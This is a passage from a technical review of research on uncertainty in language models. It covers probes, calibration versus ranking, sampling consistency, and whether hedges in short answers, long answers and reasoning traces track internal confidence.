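Obeso and colleagues also ran each model's LoRA probe on text that other models had written. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. This is useful for building detectors, but it makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the writer's uncertainty. A model reading another model's text has no access to the probabilities or activations that produced it, so the probe must respond to features of the text and to the reading model's own knowledge. Larger models made better detectors, which fits this explanation, although their probes also had more trainable parameters.

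The writer may still have an uncertainty signal of its own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for one using short factual and mathematical questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's state after reading the question or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own state offered little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal about one model's success also predicted the other's.

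The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own state had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's state for factual questions and none for mathematics. The size of that advantage is hard to interpret because each model succeeds exactly where the other fails, so any information the other model's state carries about its own success makes its probe less accurate. Still, the result suggests that some information about factual recall is specific to each model, though much of what a correctness probe detects is not.

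What a probe learns also depends on its training data. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of short-answer probes on short questions, but probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than long-answer probes on long answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that prompts eliciting reasoning and labels based on matching words often make probes worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

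How well probes transfer to new data also varies by model and task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when tested on a new set of questions. Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than that baseline. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used one model to check whether source documents supported another model's text. Its probes reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in a new dataset but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, although the training data had included summaries. A probe may therefore give a low score because the text differs from its training data, regardless of how uncertain the model is.

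### Whole responses and single claims

The unit of text matters as much as the measure of confidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models, now several generations old, on biographies and other long factual answers. GPT-4o split each answer into single-fact claims and checked them against Wikipedia and search results. The researchers then estimated the tested model's confidence in each claim, both from further samples and by asking it about the claim afterwards.

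Calibration was generally worse for claims than for whole responses. When Mistral 7B judged its own claims in biographies with the original context in view, the expected calibration error was 24.8% across claims and 8.3% across responses. Some of this difference arises because errors in individual claims can cancel when confidence is averaged over a response. For example, if half the claims in an answer have a confidence of 0.9, half have 0.5, and 70% of each half are true, the average confidence of 0.7 matches the accuracy of the response, but each claim's confidence is 0.2 away from the accuracy of its half.

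Even when the unit is a single claim, "sampling consistency" can be calculated in different ways. Suppose that 2 of 20 new answers say the bridge has a toll house and the other 18 don't mention one. One method in the 2024 paper divides the number of supporting answers by the total, which gives 0.10. Another ignores the answers that don't mention a toll house, which gives 1.00. The rule from Liu and colleagues counts each omission as half a contradiction, which gives 0.55. In Llama 3 8B's biographies, the first method separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the second. Omissions were evidently informative there, perhaps because the details that a model seldom repeats are often invented. But a model can also omit a true detail because it is uninteresting.

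Confidence estimates from sampling and from the model's own judgements agreed less across claims than across responses, and several of the claim-level correlations were weak. Combining one estimate of each kind improved the results. For Llama 3 8B on questions from real users' chats, the best combination raised the AUROC to 0.88, from 0.82 for sampling alone and 0.80 for the model's numerical rating alone. This gain could mean that the two kinds of estimate capture different kinds of uncertainty, but averaging two noisy measurements of the same quantity would also help. Combining two estimates of the same kind helped little, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

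Scoring whole responses can introduce a further problem. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures on four tasks, one of which asked for long factual answers. The link with unsupported content varied widely and was often weak, and the best measures differed between tasks and models. But the long-answer task combined accuracy with quantity:

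F1@32 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of claims with support and R is the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32. An answer with ten claims, all of them supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.31, so its score is 0.48. The main analysis counted every long answer below 0.5 as an error. A measure that correctly showed high confidence in those ten claims would lose marks for it.

### How confidence changes with position

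The 2024 study divided each answer's claims into five equal, consecutive parts. When the model judged its own claims, its average confidence fell as the text went on. When confidence was measured by sampling, it was lowest in the middle. The paper suggests that introductions and conclusions contain general statements that recur across samples, such as that a person is famous, while the middle contains details that vary between samples. Earlier work based on token probabilities had found that confidence rises over long outputs. The three kinds of measurement thus give different patterns, though not all from the same models and texts.

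Token probabilities may rise only because the earlier text narrows what can follow, as it did for the bridge's age. Such a rise isn't evidence that the later claims are right, and early errors seem to lead to later ones.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied this with SALT, a benchmark on which they tested more than 50 models. Its main analysis covers six tasks, each with exactly one correct long output:

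- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, another matrix operation
- predicting the output of a program
- deducing truth values from logical formulas
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement
- collecting all words of one category, such as animals, from a passage in order

A program can therefore check every item without a human or model judge.

Models were more accurate early in an output than later. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Some of this link between earlier and later errors could come from the scoring, which compares items by position. If a model skips one letter of DNA, every later letter may count as wrong.

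An intervention gives better evidence. On the DNA task, the researchers changed earlier letters in the model's own output, either corrupting correct ones or fixing wrong ones, and had it generate a later letter again. The edits didn't change the right answer, which depended only on the prompt, but corrupting the earlier text made errors more likely. Fixing it made them less likely, though the effect was smaller. Errors anywhere in the preceding output had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy, but 95% of that decline had occurred by about the 67th letter.

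If prose behaves similarly, the same claim could be less reliable in a draft that already contains errors than in one without errors, and sampling consistency would average over both kinds of draft.

Fiction is a more extreme case, because sampling consistency barely makes sense there. A new sample that gives the heroine a different name doesn't make the original name doubtful. The relevant error is a contradiction with the story's own earlier text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, used a language model to look for such contradictions in stories with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and found that they tended to appear around the middle of a story. In two Qwen3 models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher token-level entropy than the stories as a whole.

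Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models do not err unknowingly. Contradictions often involve names, dates and quantities, and entropy may be high at such details even where the story is consistent. A comparison with consistent passages of the same kind would show how much of the increase in entropy is due to the errors. Their detector also found only 55% of the contradictions in a test set with planted errors, so the passages it flagged may not be typical of contradictions in general.

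### Calibration without ranking

SALT also shows that a measure can be right on average and still fail to identify which items are wrong. Amit and colleagues computed AUROC in two ways. The pooled version compares items from all outputs, so a model scores higher if it is more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones. The within-output version compares only items from the same output, which is closer to the position of someone reading a single answer. For single items, many models had a within-output AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, often not much better than guessing. Pooled AUROC was higher for whole lines than for single items, while calibration changed much less with unit size.

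Each task has only one correct output, so freedom of wording can't explain these poor scores. The token probabilities themselves often fail to single out the wrong item. However, the tasks are mostly computations and transformations, so the results may differ for biographies.

Improving calibration can harm ranking. One common correction sorts items into bins by confidence and gives every item the observed accuracy of its bin. This produced the lowest calibration error in SALT but worsened the AUROC, as expected when items with different confidence values are given the same one. Among the formulas for combining token probabilities, taking the highest probability worked best for calibration, and summing the log-probabilities worked best for ranking. Both kinds of measure beat the confidence scores that models stated when asked.

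The two properties diverged further in models that reasoned. Compared with matched models that did not reason, their final outputs had 78.2% higher precision and 60.8% lower calibration error, but 23.3% lower AUROC. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy explained the better calibration. These figures cover only the final outputs, so they don't show whether the measures agree within reasoning traces.

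### Testing whether the signals measure the same thing

In other sciences, two instruments that work independently support each other if they agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied a test of this kind to stated confidence, probes and agreement among samples. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on short factual questions and mathematics problems, and set their main hypotheses in advance.

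Stated confidence correlated with the probe at only 0.086, whereas the probe and the samples agreed moderately in most settings. The researchers had trained the probe to predict whether the samples would differ, so the two measures were not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues compared token probabilities with semantic entropy on classification tasks and likewise concluded that the two capture different aspects of reliability.

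Stated confidence didn't even agree with itself. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and through a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one cost two, and a pass scored zero. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

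p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

so answering pays whenever p is above two-thirds. Yet among the answers to which the models had given a confidence of 90 or more, they chose to pass 26.8% of the time. If stated confidence changes this much with the form of the request, its failure to match an internal measure may say as much about the request as about the model.

The study also separates calibration from the ability to tell right from wrong, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Apart from small effects of binning, it breaks down as

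Brier = reliability error − resolution + base uncertainty.

Reliability error measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how far accuracy at different confidence levels departs from overall accuracy, and base uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers. On the 842 questions for which all three signals were available, the results were:

| Signal | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
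|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration but the worst resolution. The researchers had rescaled it to match accuracy, and the rescaled values mostly stayed close to the average success rate. Agreement among samples was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution.

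Finally, they tested whether the probe needed the model's computation by training a baseline classifier on only the words in the question. In 9 of 11 factual settings, this classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. At its best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 11, although picking the best of 21 layers favours the probe. Deeper layers probably add something, but much of what looks like self-knowledge in early layers may be a reaction to the kind of question.

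### What a claim about tracking has to specify

On the readout view, a hedge should match a state that the model has when it writes the hedge. Agreement across twenty sampled answers is not such a state, because the model writes each answer without access to the other nineteen. The model's activations might predict that agreement, but that needs a separate test. A hedge that doesn't track sampling consistency could therefore still reflect some other internal state.

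A weak correlation between hedges and one internal measure can't show that hedges follow no internal state, as the style view claims, particularly if the measure mostly reflects how many ways a claim can be worded or how samples that omit the claim are counted. The separate-signal view requires evidence that the model holds a better signal than its words express. A probe may find errors that the words conceal, but if it works almost as well on another model's text, its success doesn't show that the model that wrote the text had such a signal.

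The statement that a model's hedges track its internal uncertainty is incomplete unless it names the measure and the unit of text. The unhedged claim "has five arches" is consistent with the model's entropy and its repeated samples but not with the probe. A more useful statement would be that hedged claims in a model's biographies have less support across ten new samples than unhedged claims in the same biography, with a stated rule for counting samples that don't mention the claim. Another researcher could test that statement and might find it false.

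## Whether hedges in answers fall on the claims the model is unsure of

Few experiments have tested whether hedged claims have less support in new samples from the model than unhedged claims in the same answer. Most studies of hedging have used questions with very short answers, so they compare hedging between answers rather than between claims within one answer.

### Hedging in short answers

In the first experiments, Yona and colleagues (2024) put factual questions to five models, from the small Gemini Nano to GPT-4, and asked for answers of at most one sentence. Without further instructions, none of the models hedged, even though their answers often varied between samples, particularly on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on cMFG, a measure of faithful calibration, close to the 0.5 of a model that never hedges.

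Models told to hedge uncertain answers did hedge, but the results were uneven. Gemini Ultra's score rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. Adding four worked examples to the instruction lowered Gemini Ultra's PopQA score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in two of the best cases, how decisively a model answered correlated only weakly with how consistently it gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly, because the models hedged some consistent answers and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

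Liu and colleagues extended the test in 2025 to 16 models and ten datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five simple prompts for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, and no single prompt worked best on every dataset. In a 2026 summary, Yona and colleagues gave scores of about 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

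Some of the lowest scores are partly a product of the metric. If a model's answers cover every level of confidence, cMFG cannot fall below 0.25. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on one dataset, so their answers there must have covered only part of the scale.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each model sounded less sure on the datasets where it was less sure. The correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was clearly positive in only two of the 16 models. The highest was 0.65, in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the instruction-tuned version had −0.09. The tuned version still scored better on cMFG, with 0.60 against 0.53 under the best prompts. The decisiveness of its wording was closer to its confidence on average but did not rise and fall with it, as one would expect if training had taught it a general level of caution. However, Qwen2.5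 7B showed no comparable drop in correlation, and correlations between dataset averages don't show which individual answers a model hedges.

### What metacognitive prompts add

Liu and colleagues then tried system prompts that drew on research on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most successful type described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and supplied examples of hedges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten versions. Across all datasets, these prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.24 over a basic instruction to express uncertainty, with little effect on accuracy. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the basic instruction 83% of the time.

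To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers removed the description of metacognition and kept the sample hedges. They compared the versions on PopQA (the ranges cover prompts from the two writers):

| Model | Basic instruction | Sample hedges only | Description and sample hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
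| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive description, which Liu and colleagues conclude is crucial, clearly helps, but the sample hedges alone produced between half and three-quarters of the gain. A list of phrases contains no information about what a model knows, so much of the improvement may come from hedging more often. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, which a model would get by attaching the same moderate hedge to every answer. Higher cMFG therefore doesn't show that the hedges moved to the answers the model was unsure of.

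### Whether a model uses its hedges consistently

These scores compare a model's hedges with how people would read them. A model could fail that test and still hedge informatively if it used each phrase in its own consistent way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan test this weaker requirement. For each phrase E, they calculate its marker internal confidence:

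MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s),

where the sum runs over the S sentences that contain the phrase and conf(s) is the sampling consistency of sentence s. Suppose a model writes "probably" in three sentences with a consistency of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The marker internal confidence of "probably" is then 0.8. If "probably" keeps that value in other tasks and "possibly" stays near 0.5, a reader could learn what the model means by each word.

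They tested 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The prompt asked for brief answers and told the models to hedge where they were uncertain, at most once per sentence, so the results concern prompted hedges in short answers. They counted only phrases that a model used at least ten times in a task, and they treated having no hedge as a separate phrase.

Liu and Cohan used the average internal confidence of sentences containing a phrase to predict the internal confidence of new sentences containing it. The mean error was 0.08 to 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

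The phrases also differed little from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their averages was typically 8% to 29% of the mean. If the mean were 0.75 and the standard deviation 20% of it, a typical phrase would be about 0.15 from the mean, which is less than GPT-5's error across datasets. A reader who learned what "probably" and "possibly" meant in one task could easily confuse them in the next.

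The order of the phrases at first looked more stable. Liu and Cohan ranked the phrases by marker internal confidence in each dataset and correlated the rankings between datasets. Then they repeated the analysis without the unhedged sentences:

| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
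| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In four of these five models, much of the apparent consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Part of the drop in correlation may be mechanical, since removing an item that always ranks near one end tends to lower it. Still, the models evidently do not distinguish fine degrees of doubt consistently across tasks. Whether hedges fall on doubtful claims depends more on the simpler contrast between hedging and not hedging. If a model is regularly less sure when it hedges than when it doesn't, its hedges are informative even if it uses "probably" and "possibly" interchangeably.

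The internal confidence behind a phrase also rose with the model's accuracy on a dataset, with a correlation above 0.6 in seven of the 13 models. A model may therefore use "probably" for answers it is less confident in than others in the same task, rather than for answers at a fixed level of confidence. It is unclear how this would work in a long answer, which can mix famous facts with obscure ones.

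Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four models. In all four, the prompt made different phrases signal more similar levels of internal confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread between phrases fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. Prompts of this type bring hedging closer to human expectations, but this result strengthens the suspicion that they mainly change how often and how strongly a model hedges.

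### What "very likely" means to people and to models

People read "very likely" as a strong statement. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gathered human ratings of 115 such phrases from research in psychology and decision science. They then estimated how strongly each phrase indicates a correct answer when GPT-4o uses it. Their method assigns each phrase a number between 0 and 1, averages the numbers within an answer, and adjusts them until the averages best predict which answers are correct. Because many phrases are rare, the method also pulls phrases with similar spelling towards similar values.

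On a set of science questions, the results for GPT-4o differed sharply from human usage:

| Phrase | Human value | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The fitted numbers come from the correctness of GPT-4o's answers and not from its internal state, so they don't show what it "means" by a phrase. They also don't show that every answer with "likely" was false, since the lowest value is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1, as if the researchers had stretched the values to fill the scale. The order of the values is more informative. GPT-4o's "I think" was apparently a better sign of a correct answer than its "very likely", the reverse of the human ranking.

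Values fitted to one model still worked moderately well for others, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72 on the same set of questions, so models seem to hedge in somewhat similar ways. But the prompts included a list of uncertainty phrases, which may have made the models' hedging more similar.

Human readers also disagree about how much confidence a hedge conveys. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as 30% or 70% confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents a hedge's confidence as a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1.

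Most studies reduce a hedge to one number and have a language model assign it. Tao and colleagues compared scores assigned this way with average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's typical error was about 17 points with the 2024 scoring prompt from Yona and colleagues, and about 14 with a simpler prompt. A small model trained on human ratings reduced the error to 7. The test probably favours the small model somewhat, because it learned from sentences in the same collection and because the researchers had discarded about three-quarters of the ratings as outliers or mistakes, which removed much of the disagreement between readers.

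Random errors by the judge make hedges appear less faithful than they are. If the errors have nothing to do with the tested model's confidence, then

r(judge, confidence) = r(judge, readers) × r(readers, confidence),

where r is a correlation, "judge" and "readers" stand for their scores of decisiveness, and "confidence" is the model's internal confidence. The 2024 scoring setup correlated with human ratings at only 0.21, so even hedges that matched internal confidence perfectly would have shown a correlation of just 0.21. The weak correlation that Yona and colleagues found in prompted answers may therefore owe something to the judge. Their finding that models did not hedge without an instruction is safe, because detecting it takes no fine scoring.

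The problem may be worse in long texts. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.884 for short texts but agreed with them less closely for long ones.

A judge can also make hedges look more faithful than they are. Tao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Belem and colleagues, who found that how a language model interprets a hedge depends heavily on its prior beliefs. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "probably" opened in 1874 and that its engineer was "probably" Thomas Reed. If the date fits the judge's prior beliefs, the judge may score the first claim as more decisive, although the hedge is the same. The model that wrote the answer is likely to be more confident in the date too, so the judge's scores would suggest that the wording tracks the model's confidence even though the wording never varied. Liu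 and Cohan avoid this problem by using a language model only to identify the hedges, not to score them.

### How much a hedge tells a reader

Hedges can be linked to errors but too weakly to be useful. The five models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged, without being asked to, in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a statistically significant difference.

For a signal that is either present or absent, AUROC depends only on those two rates:

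AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 ≈ 0.57.

The study used three levels of certainty and got a score of 0.56, barely above guessing. At the study's error rate, about 443 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. The models would hedge 109 of those and 62 of the correct answers. Checking only the 171 hedged answers would find about a quarter of the errors, while checking 171 answers at random would find 17%.

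The other 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. These figures include some weakly hedged answers, because the raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. The study didn't measure internal uncertainty, so it can't separate the unhedged wrong answers that the models doubted from those they were sure of.

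Tao and colleagues' results help distinguish the two because they compared hedges with an internal measure in the same models. Their hardest test was SimpleQA, a set of short questions that even strong models often get wrong. Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3 235B's hedges distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51, while the internal measure, based on the meanings of repeated samples, reached 0.75. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.47 and 0.78. Both models had usable information about their errors that their wording did not convey, as the separate-signal view predicts.

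Telling models to hedge when uncertain narrowed the gap in some of them. Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.70, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5 barely improved, from 0.50 to 0.53. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it, which is a more hopeful view than Yona and colleagues take. Part of the gain may come from refusals, because the scoring counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. A model could therefore raise its AUROC by declining more questions, without placing its hedges better.

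The same experiment shows why findings about confidence scores may not apply to hedges. When Tao and colleagues asked for a numerical score instead, GPT-5's scores had an AUROC of 0.72, much better than its hedges, while Claude Sonnet 4's scores had an AUROC of 0.49, much worse than its hedges.

The absence of a hedge can be especially hard to interpret. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system whose answers include a claim about what the model itself knows, and the table groups these claims by wording:

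| Wording | Qwen version, correct | Llama version, correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such phrase | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls as the wording becomes less confident. But 67% of the Qwen version's answers contained no phrase indicating confidence or doubt, and these were correct much less often than the answers worded as certain. A reader who took the lack of such a phrase as a sign of confidence would trust these answers too much.

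### Hedges in long answers

Researchers can compare hedged and unhedged claims within one long answer, but long answers are hard to compare across models because one model may hedge about a film's budget while another never mentions it. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by telling the model what to cover. A typical request is to introduce a film, including its director, cast, release date, running time and awards. The benchmark contains about 4,000 such requests about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, along with a separate short question for each requested aspect.

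The researchers asked a model each short question five times. If none of the five answers was correct, they counted that aspect as unknown to the model. They then asked for the full paragraph and explicitly told the model to express uncertainty about any aspect it was unsure of. GPT-4o sorted the aspects of each paragraph into correct, incorrect and uncertain.

The ten models, all from 2023 and 2024, flagged few of the aspects they didn't know, from 0.8% for Llama 3 70B to 6.0% for GPT-4. Many of their flags fell on aspects they did know.

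How well the models placed their flags depends on how much they didn't know in the first place, which the published figures make it possible to work out. Yang and colleagues report the share of all aspects that a model handled properly, either by answering a known one correctly or by flagging an unknown one:

E = (1 − u)K + uU,

where u is the share of aspects that are unknown, K the share of known aspects that the model answered correctly, and U the share of unknown aspects that it flagged. For GPT-4, E = 0.748, K = 0.872 and U = 0.060, which gives u = 0.15. The same steps yield the last two columns of this table:

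| Model | Unknown aspects flagged | Flags that fell on unknown aspects | Share of aspects unknown | Known aspects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 13.8% | 15% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1% | 41.2% | 38% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 40.0% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 57.8% | 51% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 2.8% | 44.3% | 32% | 1.6% |

GPT-4 expressed doubt about known and unknown aspects about equally often, so its flags were no better placed than random ones. The larger Llama and Qwen models flagged unknown aspects about twice as often as known ones, but rarely flagged either. Yang and colleagues find that open models express uncertainty more accurately than closed ones, but much of that advantage arises because more aspects were unknown to them. Qwen2 7B has the highest share of well-placed flags mainly because about half of the aspects were unknown to it, so even random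 flags would have been well placed about half the time.

These results still don't cleanly test whether hedges follow internal uncertainty, because an aspect counts as "unknown" only if the model gets it wrong in all five attempts. Suppose a model dates a bridge to 1874, the correct year, in one attempt and gives four different years in the others. The date counts as known and a hedge on it counts as misplaced, even though the model is unsure. If the model names the same wrong engineer all five times, the benchmark's scoring calls for a hedge, even though the repeated samples show no doubt. Some of the flags on known aspects may therefore have been justified. A better test could sort the aspects by how well the five short answers agree and check whether the flags fall where they disagree.

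The classification also leaves out differences of degree. Yang and colleagues' examples of uncertain wording are explicit, such as "it is unclear whether" and "I am not sure". GPT-4o may not have counted a mild hedge such as "probably", so the models could have hedged more often than reported.

Results from short answers may overstate how often models flag unknown aspects in longer ones. Eight of the ten models flagged a larger share of unknown aspects when they answered the short questions than when they wrote a paragraph.

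There is little direct evidence on where models place hedges in long answers. Most of it comes from one benchmark, *UNCLE*, which tested models that are now two or more generations old and used prompts that requested hedging. *UNCLE* also required the models to address every aspect, whereas the writer of a report or an essay chooses which claims to include. It therefore couldn't show whether the models would otherwise have left out the claims they doubted.

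## What expressions of doubt mean in long reasoning traces

Models rarely hedge in long answers, but the reasoning traces they write before answering contain many expressions of doubt. Suppose a model working out the age of the bridge writes, "It opened in 1874. Wait, maybe that was the railway. Let me check." These words have three possible explanations, which could all be true at once. They could reflect real doubt about the date. They could also lead to useful work whether or not the model had any doubt, because the text after "let me check" usually contains a check whose result the model can use. Or the model could be imitating the traces it learned from, in which such phrases follow almost every answer.

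### Comparing a trace's tone with three internal measures

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* is the broadest study of this question. It covers seven models and five datasets: competition mathematics (AIME), expert questions from many fields (HLE), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and puzzles set in short stories (MuSR). It gives the fullest results for two models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers split each trace into steps at blank lines, used a language model to score how decisive each step was, and compared the scores with three estimates of internal confidence.

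One estimate uses hidden states, but it isn't a probe. It takes the probabilities of the tokens in a step, uses similarities between hidden states to select the ones most related to the previous step, and averages them to get q. It then mixes q with the confidence carried over from earlier steps:

pᵢ = 0.4 qᵢ + 0.6 pᵢ₋₁.

If the running value is 0.90 and the next step has a q of only 0.30, the new value is still 0.66. A model that hedged this step to match its local confidence would appear too cautious.

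Another estimate looks at the five most probable next tokens at each position:

C = −(1/5) Σ log P(token) / 8,

with values above 1 cut to 1. When one token dominates, the other four have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms push C up. With one token at 0.99 and four at 0.0025, C is 0.60. But if two tokens share almost all the probability equally and the other three share 0.001, C is 0.64. A coin flip between two words can therefore score higher than near-certainty about one. The divisor of 8 is also a choice, based on the range of scores in early experiments, so the gap between C and decisiveness depends partly on that choice.

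For the third estimate, the researchers adapted sampling consistency to traces. They gave the model everything before a step, sampled ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and had a small model judge whether the original step was consistent with each. They did this for at most 20 steps per trace. The result measures how reliably the model takes the same next step given what it has already written, not how often it would reach the same conclusion from scratch.

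The three estimates led to very different conclusions about the same traces. Decisiveness correlated with token confidence at 0.63 across traces and 0.45 across steps. It correlated with sampling consistency at only 0.10 across traces and 0.16 across steps, and with the hidden-state estimate at 0.21 across steps.

The correlation of 0.63 is weaker evidence for the readout view than it looks, because decisiveness and token confidence both come from the same words. A line of algebra sounds decisive and has predictable tokens, while a passage of deliberation sounds hesitant and could continue in many ways. The two measures would therefore rise and fall together as a trace moved between calculation and discussion, even if the model never assessed its answer.

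The low correlations have problems too. The scoring prompt includes a bare question as an example, with a decisiveness score of 0.011, so "Wait, is that right?" would probably score close to zero even though it makes no claim. It is also unclear what it would mean for a sampled continuation to be consistent with such a question.

Consistency from one step to the next also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. In one MuSR story, a character moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where someone who didn't see the move would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps, gave the wrong answer and had a sampling consistency of 1.00. The DeepSeek model wrote 147 steps, gave the right answer and had a sampling consistency of 0.54.

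Averaged over the five datasets, the DeepSeek model's faithful calibration (cMFG\*) was 0.77 with the hidden-state estimate, 0.78 with token confidence and 0.66 with sampling. QwQ-32B scored 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67. The researchers call these scores moderate, but cMFG\* covers only the range of confidence that a model shows, so a constant tone scores even higher than under the original metric. If a model's confidence were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0 across traces and stayed the same within each trace, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 would score 0.90.

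Both models also sounded fairly sure when they were nearly always wrong. On HLE, the DeepSeek model answered only 6.3% of questions correctly, but its average decisiveness was 0.68. Its internal estimates were similar, at 0.65 to 0.73, so its tone matched those estimates much better than it matched its accuracy.

### How reasoning training changes the tone

The clearest evidence that models learn doubt as a manner of writing comes from a comparison of models before and after reasoning training. The trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces on mathematics and science problems. On SuperGPQA, the results were:

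| Model | Decisiveness | Hidden-state estimate | Token confidence | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 800 |
| After reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 800 |
| After reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 8,100 |

Llama's decisiveness was 0.04 below its hidden-state estimate before the training and 0.43 below it afterwards. The model had begun to question and correct itself at length, while both internal estimates rose slightly. Its cMFG\* fell from 0.82 to 0.53 with the hidden-state estimate and from 0.80 to 0.60 with token confidence. Qwen's token confidence fell, but by much less than its decisiveness.

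We would expect this if the model had copied the style of its training traces. But neither estimate measures confidence in the answer. If the training traces usually put "wait" after an answer, the model will give that word a high probability, and token confidence will be high exactly where the text sounds most doubtful. The results therefore show only that the new hesitation doesn't reflect less certainty about what to write next. The model may still have become less sure of its answers. Sampling might have helped to settle this, but the comparison did not include it.

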